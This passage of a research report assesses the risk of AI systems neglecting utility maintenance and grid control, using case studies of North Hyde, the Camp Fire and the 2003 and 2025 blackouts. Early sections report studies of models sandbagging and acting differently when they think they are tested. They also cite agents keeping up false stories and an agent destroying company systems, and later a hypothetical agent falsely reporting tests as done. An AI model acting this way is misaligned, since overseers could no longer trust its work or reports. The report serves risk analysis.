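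*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Asking models to think harder does not reliably reduce omission bias. When Lee and colleagues told their eight main models to reason step by step, the average rate of inaction in both versions fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, but action in both versions rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking the models to imagine the same situation with the default reversed raised omission bias to 56.7%. Having them state a moral principle first lowered the bias on average but raised it from 49.1% to 89.6% in Llama-3.1-8B.

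These experiments measured what models advise in hard moral cases, not whether they do the work they are given. Applying the results to a model that fails to raise a work order is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one. If a model does lean towards inaction, whoever decides what happens by default has a lot of influence over the result. A utility could arrange for an overdue inspection to go ahead unless someone cancels it, though this would lead to some unnecessary inspections.

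### From experiments to infrastructure

Withholding work deserves attention because it is easy to do and looks like ordinary error. An AI system would need authority over equipment to black out a district by switching it off, but it needs only the job of ranking transformers to leave a faulty one in service. Companies give out that job freely, as the three degrees of authority show. A utility whose ranking system normally misses four faults in 40 would hardly notice a fifth, and even after an accident it is hard to tell whether the system refused to flag the fault or was unable to.

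Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that the same tendencies will do more damage as companies give agents more critical work. They also found cases in which Google's Gemini models mistook a real conversation for a test and adjusted their behaviour. A model that holds back only in tests might therefore hold back in real work if it mistakes that work for a test, although the researchers found no case of this.

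The sandbagging experiments are artificial, however. Researchers wrote the goals, the threats and sometimes the instruction to fail, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do. Much of the evidence that a model underperformed deliberately comes from its chain of thought, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that this text doesn't always reflect what produced the answer.

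Withholding maintenance for a whole season would also require consistency, which these experiments do not measure. The scheduler would have to skip the same transformer every week, perhaps with no memory of earlier sessions, and give matching explanations to anyone who asked. Evidence on moral questions suggests this could be difficult. Himmelreich put the same trolley question to the same version of GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%.

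Some agents in the incident study kept up a false story. One posed as a different AI model for seven hours, and xAI's Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. But a model can keep up a false story without any plan, by inventing a plausible answer each time someone asks.

A deliberate campaign of neglect would require a model to act consistently, which is a good reason to doubt that a model would carry one out. This is a much weaker reason to doubt that a model could neglect the same work repeatedly, because a bias from training or a blind spot for one type of fault can recur in every session without memory or a plan.

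None of these studies documents an AI system deliberately withholding work in live infrastructure. The nearest incident is the cloud computing outage, in which Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, deleted and rebuilt part of the company's systems and caused 13 hours of disruption. The harm came from an action rather than an omission, and limited ability may explain what Kiro did.

The lack of a case is only mildly reassuring. The incident study covered a single social network, where programmers and AI enthusiasts are over-represented, and confidentiality rules may keep employees from posting what they see at work. A utility would also have to notice the omission before anyone could report it, and many utilities reportedly can't reconstruct what their AI systems did. Even so, utilities currently have more reason to prepare for an AI agent that wrongly reports an inspection as complete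 than for one that secretly decides not to order it.

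## How much damage follows when maintenance is skipped?

Skipped maintenance usually does no noticeable damage. Equipment tends to have some life left when a job falls due, and other equipment often takes over when it fails. The exceptions range from a night without power to the destruction of a town. Two of the best documented cases are a substation fire in London in 2025 and a wildfire in California in 2018, which each started when one small part failed. People had neglected those parts, but an AI system that scheduled maintenance could leave the same jobs undone.

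### A bad oil test in London

North Hyde substation, in west London, belongs to National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales. In early 2025 the substation had three large transformers that reduced the voltage from 275,000 to 66,000 volts for the local networks. Electricity enters these transformers through bushings, which are insulated connectors containing oil. Moisture in a bushing can weaken the insulation until current jumps across it.

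After the fire, the government and the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's grid, to investigate. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) traces the failure back to July 2018, when National Grid sampled the oil in the bushings of a transformer dating from 1968. One bushing had a moisture reading in the most serious category, which under the company's guidance meant "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". Until it was replaced, the transformer was supposed to stay out of service unless the company took other precautions.

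The reading went into National Grid's online system, but nobody took the required action. The transformer returned to service and ran for more than six and a half years before it caught fire. This closely resembles the invented case of the oil-test scheduler, where a bad result was also on file and no work order was issued. The omission is easy to identify because a written rule specified the required action.

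National Grid had several chances to catch the mistake. In December 2020 it issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling, but the procedure did not require anyone to go back over old results. The transformer was also due for basic maintenance, which the company scheduled four times:

| Planned date | Why the work did not go ahead |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | National Grid gave priority to riskier work |
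| October 2022 | A neighbouring transformer at North Hyde developed a problem |
| September 2024 | A defect at another substation meant that the grid needed North Hyde in service |
| May 2025 | National Grid moved the work to November 2025 to make better use of its resources |

Each of these reasons is sensible, and a good scheduler, human or AI, might have made the same choices. The postponements were also not the original omission. National Grid told NESO that basic maintenance does not include sampling the oil in the bushings. NESO argues that the company could have taken samples while the transformer was switched off, and that a new sample might have drawn attention to the old one.

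From December 2022, National Grid carried out a thermal imaging inspection and a radio interference survey every three months to compensate for the overdue maintenance. These checks could not detect moisture, though they might have detected its effects. The last round, in December 2024, raised no concerns, and the next was due on 23 March 2025, three days after the fire.

The company's annual health score for the transformer was 12.7 on a scale where 100 means the end of a transformer's working life, so there seemed to be no reason to replace it. But the score left out bushings because they are replaceable parts. An AI system that ranked transformers by this score would have put this one well down the list. It would have assessed the rest of the transformer correctly but missed the bushing that was about to fail.

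NESO considers moisture the most likely cause but is not certain, because the fire destroyed so much of the evidence. Ofgem (2025) called the cause a "preventable, technical fault".

### From one bushing to three transformers

The bushing failed at 23:21 on 20 March 2025. Relays disconnected the burning transformer in about a tenth of a second, and the substation's standby transformer switched in automatically. No customer lost power, which is the outcome the N-1 rule is meant to ensure.

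That lasted 28 minutes. The burning transformer stood next to another of the same age, with little space and no fire barrier between them, and the wind blew the heat and flames towards its control wiring. National Grid also thinks that flying porcelain from the bushing damaged the second transformer. At 23:49 relays disconnected it too. The standby transformer was more than 30 metres away and undamaged, but it was fed through the same circuit, so it lost power at the same moment.

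Later building standards would have required more distance or a barrier. The old site had room for neither, so National Grid installed a fire suppression system in 2002. A company review in 2022 found that the system did not work. In July 2024 a fire risk assessment found it still out of service, warned that a transformer fire "would not be suitably suppressed", and made repair of the pump a high priority. Eight months later, the pump had still not been repaired.

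A working fire suppression system might not have saved the substation. National Grid argues such systems are unlikely to put out an explosive fire, and the London Fire Brigade thinks the initial failure probably damaged the equipment anyway. NESO could not establish what difference a working system would have made. The broken pump is therefore good evidence of how long a known fault in a safety system can go unrepaired, but it does little to show that a repair would have kept the power on.

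National Grid handled the overdue maintenance and the broken pump through separate processes and had no assessment of the combined risk to the site. Someone deciding whether to postpone work on the transformer again had no routine way of learning that the fire suppression system there was not working.

### What the fire cost

The failure cut power to 71,655 customers, counting each home or business as one. Engineers reconnected about 42,000 within an hour by feeding them from other substations. NESO's *North Hyde Review Interim Report* (2025) adds that these backup routes reached full capacity at about 04:00, with 4,868 households still without power. All homes had power again by 12:24 the next day.

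Heathrow Airport was among the customers. Only one of its three supply points normally depended on North Hyde, but that one fed systems the whole airport needed. Engineers could switch those systems to the other supplies by hand, which they expected to take 10 to 12 hours. Heathrow closed at 01:11. All the terminals had power by 10:56, but passengers could not return until safety checks were done.

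Reuters' *UK's Heathrow defends decision to shut airport amid blame game* puts the closure at 18 hours and the cost to airlines at tens of millions of pounds. City AM's *Heathrow* reports that the closure disrupted the journeys of more than 270,000 passengers and that airlines put their costs at £80 million to £100 million. The airlines had an interest in a high figure, but even the lower estimates far exceed the price of a bushing.

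Heathrow contributed to its own losses. Its managers knew that losing one supply point would stop operations, but thought such a loss unlikely because they expected the grid to be reliable. Their risk register included a ring of cable that could have made switching faster, but they had not fully explored the idea. National Grid's chief executive said afterwards that the network could have supplied the airport throughout. Most of the economic damage therefore depended on how one customer had arranged its wiring, and National Grid and NESO say they did not know about that arrangement.

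The wider grid was barely affected. The substation had been carrying about 0.4% of national demand, and frequency and voltage stayed within their permitted ranges. The skipped repair had destroyed a large transformer and closed Europe's largest airport, but it did not cause cascading failures.

### Was North Hyde an exception?

Ofgem opened an investigation on 2 July 2025 into whether National Grid had broken its legal duty to maintain an efficient network, or the licence condition that requires it to have adequate resources. Opening the case did not imply a finding against the company. Ofgem's case page, *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations*, still listed the case as open in March 2026. That month National Grid agreed to pay £20 million over a different substation, Harker in Cumbria, after accepting what Ofgem (2026) describes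 as licence failures there.

Ofgem also wanted to know whether other important substations were at risk, so National Grid hired the engineering consultancy DNV to audit 20 of them. Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *DNV Independent Asset Audit*, found National Grid's practice broadly good. Among the equipment with the worst health indicators, they found no case where human error had led the company to miss necessary work. Almost all basic, intermediate and major maintenance was on time, as were 93.8% of oil samples from the main tanks of transformers.

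For bushings, the part that failed at North Hyde, only 72.8% of work orders were completed on time (25 of 92 were late). Engineers have to switch off the transformer to sample a bushing, and the grid cannot always run without it. The figure is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that the checks most likely to be late are the ones that take equipment out of service, whatever their importance.

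National Grid's work orders for discovered faults had no due dates, so Cliteur and colleagues could not say whether the company completed them on time. They note that other companies also work this way. Without a due date, nobody can say when a delayed repair becomes an omission. An AI scheduler that inherited these work orders could leave one open for years without breaking a rule.

Ofgem's *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026) asked the company for target dates, better follow-up of postponed work, a closer look at why bushing samples were late, and clearer wording in the guidance on bushings. National Grid (2026) replied two days later that it had already clarified the guidance. It promised to follow up postponed work more firmly by the end of April and said new software for managing its equipment would go live during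 2026.

### The Camp Fire

The company at North Hyde had the information it needed but did not act on it. Before the Camp Fire, the deadliest wildfire in California's history, another company had not looked closely enough to get the information it needed.

On the morning of 8 November 2018, a steel hook holding up an insulator and a live cable broke on a transmission tower in the mountains of northern California. The cable swung against the tower, and the electric arc dropped molten metal into dry vegetation. The Butte County District Attorney's *Camp Fire Public Report* (2020) describes the hook as nearly a century old. The hook hung from a hole in a steel plate, and decades of small movements had worn the metal away.

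Strong winds drove the fire through the town of Paradise within hours. California's fire agency, Cal Fire, counts 85 deaths and 18,804 destroyed buildings, and the loss of electricity caused almost none of this harm.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) owned the line and patrolled it from the air and the ground, but a worn hook high on a tower is hard to see from either. Investigators at the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, concluded in 2019 that nobody had climbed that tower to inspect it since at least 2001, and that a climbing inspection could have revealed the wear in time. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire.

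The broken hook was no bigger a fault than the damp bushing. If it had failed in a wet month, it would probably have put one line out of service until a crew repaired it. The damage was worse because of the wind, the dry ground and a town in the fire's path, none of which had anything to do with the hook's condition. An estimate of the harm from a skipped inspection therefore has to cover the equipment's surroundings as well as the equipment itself.

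AI would not necessarily have helped. Software that ranks towers by risk depends on what inspectors have recorded, and if no one has climbed a tower in 17 years, the software has no measurement of the hook. It might even rank the tower as low risk because the file contains no reported faults.

### Faults that wait for an emergency

The hook and the bushing were in constant use, so it was obvious when they failed. Failures in standby equipment, such as a dead starter battery in a backup generator or a wrong setting in a relay, can stay hidden for years, and testing is the only way to find most of them.

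Skipping a test can leave an already broken device broken for longer, although it does not cause the fault. Engineers measure this effect by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function does not work when it is needed.

Suppose that a device develops undetected dangerous faults at a steady rate, λ, and that engineers test it at intervals of T and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the device is broken is zero. It then rises by about λ for every hour that passes, and reaches about λT just before the next test. If an emergency is equally likely at any time, the average chance of failure is halfway between the two:

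Probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

A device with a λ of 2 faults per million hours has about one fault in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests λT is 0.0175 and the probability of failure on demand is 0.0088. The device would fail in about one emergency in 114. With tests only every five years, the probability rises to 0.044, or about one emergency in 23.

Important functions often have two protective devices, either of which is enough. Protection fails only if both are broken. At time t after a test, the chance of that is about (λt)², where λ is each device's failure rate. The average over the test interval T is about (λT)²/3. Because the interval is squared, testing one-fifth as often makes failure about 25 times as likely.

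(Multiplying the two devices' average probabilities would give a lower figure, (λT)²/4, which is wrong if engineers test both on the same day. Both devices are then at their least reliable at the same time, just before the next test. Testing them half an interval apart brings the figure down to about (λT)²/5.)

The 25-fold increase applies only if both devices miss their tests. If one is still tested every year and the other every five years, the chance that both are broken rises only fourfold. Separate teams might each forget a test occasionally, but both would rarely do so at the same time. A single AI scheduler that wrongly treats a whole class of tests as optional would skip them for both devices.

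### When one cause disables both devices

So far the two devices have failed independently. In practice they may share a manufacturer, a power supply or a technician who makes the same mistake on both, and any of these can be a common cause that disables the two together. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that a fixed share of faults affects both devices. If that share is 5%, which is an assumption for illustration, the figures change as follows:

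| Probability of failure on demand | Yearly tests | Five-yearly tests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.0088 | 0.044 | 5 times |
| Two independent devices | 0.00010 | 0.0026 | 25 times |
| Two devices that share 5% of faults | 0.00053 | 0.0045 | 8.5 times |

With yearly tests, the shared faults make the pair about five times as likely to fail as independent devices would be, and they account for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk. Skipping tests multiplies the risk by less than 25 only because the pair was less reliable to begin with. With tests every five years, the pair would fail in about one emergency in 220, compared with one in 390 for independent devices.

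At North Hyde, the standby transformer shared a circuit with one of the transformers it was meant to replace. The standby worked, and testing it alone would not have prevented the loss.

### Where the formulas go wrong

Both formulas are accurate only when λT is small. At five years, the single-device formula gives 0.044 and the exact answer is 0.043, so the error hardly matters. If nobody tested the device for 57 years, λT would be 1 and the formula would give 0.5, while the true average is 0.37. At twice that interval, the formula for a pair of devices would give a probability above 1.

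That error exaggerates the danger, but the other common ones understate it. Faults become more frequent as equipment wears out, so a rate measured on new devices will be too low for old ones. Tests also miss some faults. If the yearly test in the example could find only 90% of faults, and the rest stayed in the device for its 20-year working life, the average probability of failure would be 0.025 instead of 0.0088.

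The emergency can also damage the protection, as the London Fire Brigade believes happened to the suppression system at North Hyde, and no testing schedule would prevent that. The formulas also hold only if engineers repair the faults they find. The North Hyde system failed its check in 2022, so its probability of failure on demand was 1 from then until its repair.

An AI agent that reported a test as complete without doing it would cause a similar error. The utility would calculate the risk from the yearly interval in its records while the real interval kept growing. In the example, after five years of false reports, the utility would still believe that the device failed in one emergency in 114, when the true figure would be about one in 11.

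### Late, usually local and sometimes very large

Harm from skipped maintenance tends to come late. If a utility stopped testing the device in the example today, the first year would be no riskier, because the next test would not yet be due. In the fifth year, the average chance of failure would be about nine times as high as before testing stopped. The damp bushing at North Hyde lasted more than six years after a reading that supposedly meant an imminent fault, and each year without a fault must have made the warning easier to overlook.

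Most neglect causes no serious damage. In May 2025, 108 of National Grid's 805 transformers were outside their normal maintenance cycle. Before the North Hyde fire, the company's last fire on a large in-service transformer was in 2013, so such fires seem to occur about once in 10,000 transformer-years. Even a badly neglected transformer will therefore probably not catch fire in any given year.

But a company with 1,000 of the standby devices in the example, each facing an emergency once in 20 years, would have 50 emergencies a year. One of its devices would fail to respond about once every two years with yearly tests, and about twice a year with tests every five years. Most of those failures would be local, like the one at North Hyde, and many would be trivial because something else would limit the damage.

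The very large losses come when several defences are weak in the same place. Suppose an accident becomes a disaster only if three independent defences all fail, and each fails once in 100 emergencies when properly maintained. All three would fail together once in a million emergencies. If neglect makes each defence ten times as likely to fail, all three would fail together once in a thousand emergencies, making disaster a thousand times as likely.

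Someone who considers each overdue job separately would see only the tenfold increases. This is why NESO recommended that companies assess the combined risk at each site, including how a failure there would affect customers. An AI system that scored jobs one at a time would have the same problem. It could rank the transformer and the fire pump correctly on separate lists without showing that they were next to each other.

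## How much damage follows when grid control actions are not taken?

The damp bushing at North Hyde lasted more than six years after its bad reading. Operators have far less time to correct a missed control action, because generation, demand and voltage change from one second to the next. In Ohio in 2003, operators had about an hour to prevent a blackout that spread across eight US states and Ontario. In Spain in 2025, the final stage lasted less than a minute, too short for anyone to stop it by hand. An AI dispatcher's inaction could have done the same damage, though the investigators did not attribute either blackout to AI.

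### An hour in Ohio

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that at 15:05 on 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of the line that failed moments later. The day was hot but not exceptional, and operators had managed higher demand earlier that summer. The investigators therefore ruled out heavy power flows, low voltages earlier in the day and unavailable generators as direct causes.

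The blackout then developed as a series of missing actions:

| Time | What happened | What nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Before August | Trees grew towards the lines | Cut them back, or study how weak the voltage around Cleveland and Akron could become |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's computer failures began, and its alarms stopped | Tell the operators that the alarms were dead |
| 15:05 | The first 345,000-volt line failed | Prepare the grid for the next loss |
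| 15:32 | A second line failed | Warn neighbouring grids of an emergency |
| 15:41 | A third line failed, and smaller lines began to follow | Cut off some customers to relieve the rest |
| 16:05 | The Sammis-Star line failed | By now it was too late |

The alarm software gave no sign that it had stopped, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. They could have found the problem with software that estimates the state of the whole grid and tests it against possible failures, but FirstEnergy did not use it that afternoon. Other companies also phoned to report trouble, but the operators were slow to connect the calls with their own lines.

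MISO, the regional coordinator, could have caught the problem, but it was monitoring important lines with outdated data, so it missed the moment when FirstEnergy's grid could no longer survive another loss. MISO and PJM, the neighboring coordinator, had no agreed procedure for handling a danger that one noticed in the other's area.

Two of the neighbours, PJM and the utility American Electric Power, did try to relieve the lines through a standard process for reducing power flows, but they did not realise that it could not solve this problem. An investigator who looked only for inactivity would have missed this omission, because people were working on the problem without taking the necessary action.

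The second line failed about 26 minutes after the first. The rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid safe again, so a crew that used all of that time could have been too late to prevent the second failure, but would still have finished half an hour before the Sammis-Star line failed. The blackout then spread beyond Ohio, and by 16:12 the northeastern grid had broken into separate pieces.

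### What load shedding could have prevented

After the third line failed, FirstEnergy's only remaining remedy was to shed load. To test whether this would have worked, the task force's engineers modelled the grid as it was just before the Sammis-Star line failed. That line was carrying about 120% of its rated current, and the voltage at one end had fallen to about 91% of normal. In the model, the engineers removed demand around Cleveland and Akron until the voltage recovered to about 96% and the line's current fell to about 101% of its rating.

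The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load in time could have averted the 2003 blackout, because the loss of the Sammis-Star line set off the wider cascade. This conclusion depends on a model, and the line would still have been at its limit after the cut. A smaller cut, or one in the wrong place, might have failed.

Operators might have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts, more than a fifth of the 6,715 megawatts the Cleveland-Akron area was using that day. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much.

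Shedding load would still have been a hard decision, because it harms particular customers immediately and, if it works, nobody sees the blackout it prevented. Some chatbots favour inaction in dilemmas where acting has a downside, and an AI adviser with the same bias might recommend load shedding too late. But the experiments on that bias included no choice like this one.

FirstEnergy's operators might also have struggled to shed load even if they had decided to. The investigators found no evidence that the company had an effective programme for doing so by hand when voltage was falling. Part of the omission therefore happened long before that afternoon, while the company still had time to write and practise such a plan.

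### How reactive power changes voltage

The Spanish blackout began with too much voltage, and understanding it requires knowing what reactive power is. Grids use alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Motors and other equipment with coils take in energy to build a magnetic field and return that energy as the current reverses. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow, which does no useful work. Engineers express it in megavars to distinguish it from the power that runs machines, which is measured in megawatts.

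By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. As Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* (2026), producing reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. The effect is mostly local, so a plant in the north of a country can do little about high voltage in the south.

A power line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power whenever it is switched on, and absorbs an amount that rises with the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 100 megavars and absorbs 150 when fully loaded, so it absorbs a net 50. At half the current, it absorbs only a quarter as much, 37.5 megavars, so it produces a net 62.5 and pushes the voltage up.

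Lightly loaded grids tend to have high voltages. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that operators should expect this on sunny days, when local solar panels meet much of the demand and the main lines carry less power. Voltage that is too high can damage equipment, so relays disconnect plants when it passes a set level.

### Less than a minute in Spain

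ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel, but it also included members from the Spanish operator and regulator.

Half an hour before the collapse, power on the Iberian grid began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting ten 400,000-volt lines and reducing exports to France, according to Bialek. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded. The operators had also switched off some reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. All of these actions made high voltage more likely afterwards.

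The sequence below comes mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with some details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 megawatts of generation |
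| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

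The three large losses add up to 2,010 megawatts, a small part of what Spain and Portugal were using. The loss of reactive power absorption did more harm. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the Granada site was absorbing 165 megavars just before it disconnected. Without that absorption, the voltage rose at other plants, their relays disconnected them, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

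Operators could not easily have foreseen the transformer's disconnection from their screens. The main grid near Granada was at 417,900 volts when the transformer disconnected, below even the 420,000-volt limit that most of Europe uses. The relay was measuring the voltage on the plant's side of the equipment, so a control room that checked only the main grid would have found nothing out of range.

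The high voltage in Spain did not count as a voltage violation under the official incident classification scale. It exceeded 1.1 times the nominal level for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only violations longer than 30 seconds. A March 2026 blog post that reprints this part of the panel's report shows the blackout as the most serious violation.

### The voltage support that did not arrive

Conventional power plants can adjust their reactive power continuously, which makes them the main defence against sudden changes in voltage. Bialek counts ten that were providing this service in Spain that day, fewer than usual. Most were in the centre and north, while the first disconnections were in the south-west.

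Spanish rules also required each plant to match the reference level of reactive power set for it at least 75% of the time. ENTSO-E found that some of these plants did not, though it allows that some may have had exemptions. The rule did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and falling short cost the owner nothing. A plant could therefore have met the rule and still failed to respond in the minute when the grid needed it.

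Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the ratio is about 0.2, so a plant generating 100 megawatts absorbs about 20 megavars. Large plants cut their output by 500 megawatts in the minute before the first disconnection. Albustami and Taha calculate that, at that ratio, the plants would have stopped absorbing about 100 megavars. The voltage was already rising, and this loss of absorption pushed it higher.

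Shunt reactors could have absorbed the excess reactive power. At 12:32, operators had about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity connected, which had been helping to steady the voltage. Someone had to decide to connect each remaining reactor and then do it manually, which the panel concluded was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Any omission therefore came earlier, when nobody had automated the reactors or kept enough of them connected.

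Two sets of simulations suggest that more voltage support could have prevented the collapse. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, simulated what would have happened if the plants with a duty to control voltage had complied. In the results, reported in its *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), the grid loses only the plants that disconnected incorrectly and does not collapse. However, Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the power plants. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations also showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but this doesn't establish who should have provided them. The panel found no single cause.

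Harmful actions also contributed to the blackout. Relays at many plants did not follow the rules or suit the needs of the grid, and some disconnected plants at voltages they should have tolerated. Disconnecting a plant when its role requires it to stay connected is a harmful action. Spain's rules left little room for such mistakes, because the main grid could run at up to 435,000 volts and some plants had to stay connected only up to that same level. Attributing the whole blackout to missing actions would therefore exaggerate how much damage omission alone can do.

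### Why load shedding failed in Spain

Engineers had designed automatic load shedding for a shortage of generation, which makes frequency fall. By 12:33:19 so many plants had disconnected that generation was short, and the equipment cut off customers. Red Eléctrica (2025) and the panel agree that the load shedding worked as planned on the main grid.

Load shedding could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Many customers' machines absorb reactive power, so cutting them off removed some of the absorption the grid still had. The lines also carried less current, which raised the voltage further. According to Power Magazine, such schemes often disconnect solar panels along with the customers on the same local lines, which makes the schemes less effective.

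Load shedding did not cause the blackout. Albustami and Taha, citing the panel's report, note that excessive voltages were widespread both before and during the shedding. It is harder to say how much the shedding added to them.

Shedding load might have saved the grid in Ohio but made matters worse in Spain. In Ohio the lines were overloaded and the voltage was low, so cutting demand would have eased both problems. A rule that an AI dispatcher must shed load in an emergency is therefore too vague to serve as a baseline. It must specify the grid conditions that require shedding, much as each entry in a System-Theoretic Process Analysis must specify what makes an action unsafe.

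The panel recommended updating Europe's defence plans so that they also respond to fast changes in voltage. Spain is unlikely to be the only country that needs this, since Balkan Green Energy News reports that ENTSO-E also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

### Relays that limit damage and spread it

Automatic protection limited the harm in both blackouts. Relays disconnect equipment before it burns, which is a large part of why grids can recover from a total collapse in hours or days. In Spain, relays also cut the lines to France when the two grids fell out of step. Apart from a small area of France, the rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance.

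Relays protect individual pieces of equipment, and what is best for one line or plant may be bad for the grid. In 2003, relays disconnected many important lines because they were overloaded, although the lines had no fault. According to a training text from PDHonline, the speed of these disconnections helped spread the cascade beyond Cleveland and Akron, and the region's relay settings were not intended to prevent one.

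Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, worked out how much fast control a grid needs to keep its relays from starting an overvoltage cascade. A relay starts a timer when the voltage reaches its limit. If the voltage drops far enough before the time runs out, the timer resets and the plant stays connected. The researchers considered relay delays of up to one second and assumed these reaction times for the controls:

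| Way of absorbing reactive power | Time before it starts to act |
|---|---|
| Electronic compensators | 0.02 seconds |
| New reactive power settings at power plants | 0.1 seconds |
| Electronically controlled reactors | 0.15 seconds |
| Manually switched reactors | 30 seconds |

A person switching reactors by hand is too slow to stop plants from disconnecting when the voltage rises, but faster controls often can, sometimes with only a small adjustment. In one simulated grid, disconnecting a large customer raised the voltage at one plant, whose relay had a delay of 0.16 seconds. When nothing else acted, the relay disconnected the plant, and nine others followed. When plants on the grid absorbed an extra 48 megavars in total, the relay's timer reset 0.028 seconds before it would have disconnected the plant, and all ten stayed connected.

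In simulations of 108 such events on four grids, there were 1,363 disconnections within two seconds when no fast action was taken, and none when the right action was taken. The simulated grids had deliberately small safety margins, so these figures show how much harm a missing control action can do, but not how often it would. The simulations also assume that each relay resets as soon as the voltage falls below its limit. Some real relays wait until the voltage has fallen further, and the grid may then need much more reserve.

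When the relays disconnected plants within 0.02 seconds, each grid had between 6 and 15 combinations of event and relay in which no reaction was fast enough. Only a step taken beforehand, such as lengthening the relay's delay, could have helped in those cases.

### Broken duties and missing ones

The seven violations that NERC identified in 2003 were of written rules, such as the 30-minute rule, though some of these rules were vague. The rules had little force because NERC membership was voluntary and NERC could not impose penalties. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's first priority was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

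No one was specifically required to take some other important actions. NERC had no detailed requirements for testing grid-monitoring software or for managing trees near power lines. A utility could therefore leave its alarms untested without clearly breaking a rule.

The task force said MISO should have ordered FirstEnergy to make its grid safe, even though MISO did not clearly have the power to do so. FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO authority over it.

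In Spain, conventional plants had a written duty to support the voltage, and some appear to have fallen short of it. Wind and solar plants had no such duty, and industry groups quoted by pv Europe say the law did not let these plants take part in voltage control. A solar plant that kept to its fixed setting helped cause a blackout in two countries, but it did not commit an omission under the definition used here.

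The missing action was a change to the rules. UKERC says Red Eléctrica had already identified the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements. Spain changed the procedure on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. But the regulator, CNMC, argues in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that the legal tools to guarantee supply existed at the time, and warns that very detailed rules can become an excuse for not meeting broader obligations. CNMC has been investigating Red Eléctrica and several power companies since April 2026.

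An AI controller that follows its instructions exactly will do nothing about a danger they leave out, and a utility that tried to list every duty would probably miss some. A general duty to keep the voltage safe would cover more situations, but it would be harder to test and easier to dispute after an accident.

The dangers were rarely new. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists causes that the 2003 blackout shared with blackouts in 1965 and 1996, including contact with trees, poor communication and too little reactive power. The panel on the Iberian blackout found causes very similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe.

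### What the two blackouts cost

| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 50 million | About 55 million |
| Power interrupted | 61,800 megawatts | More than 30,000 megawatts |
| Slowest restoration | Four days in parts of the US | About 16 hours in parts of Spain |
| Official deaths | Not comparable | Eight |
| Estimated excess deaths | About 90 in New York City | 167 in Spain, with wide uncertainty |
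| Estimated cost | $4 billion to $10 billion in the US alone | No comparable official estimate |

The American cost range is wide and excludes Canada, where economic output fell by 0.7% in August 2003, workers lost a net 18.9 million hours of work, and Ontario's manufacturers shipped C$2.3 billion less than they otherwise would have. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Deaths in New York were an estimated 28% above the number expected for the time of year, according to the review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from other causes rose by about a quarter. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable. Possible reasons for the increase include stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and heat.

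Officials in Spain and Portugal confirmed eight deaths after the 2025 blackout, four of them from dangers such as generator fumes and candle fires. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared recorded deaths with a forecast based on earlier years. They estimate 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, mostly among women aged 85 and over. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

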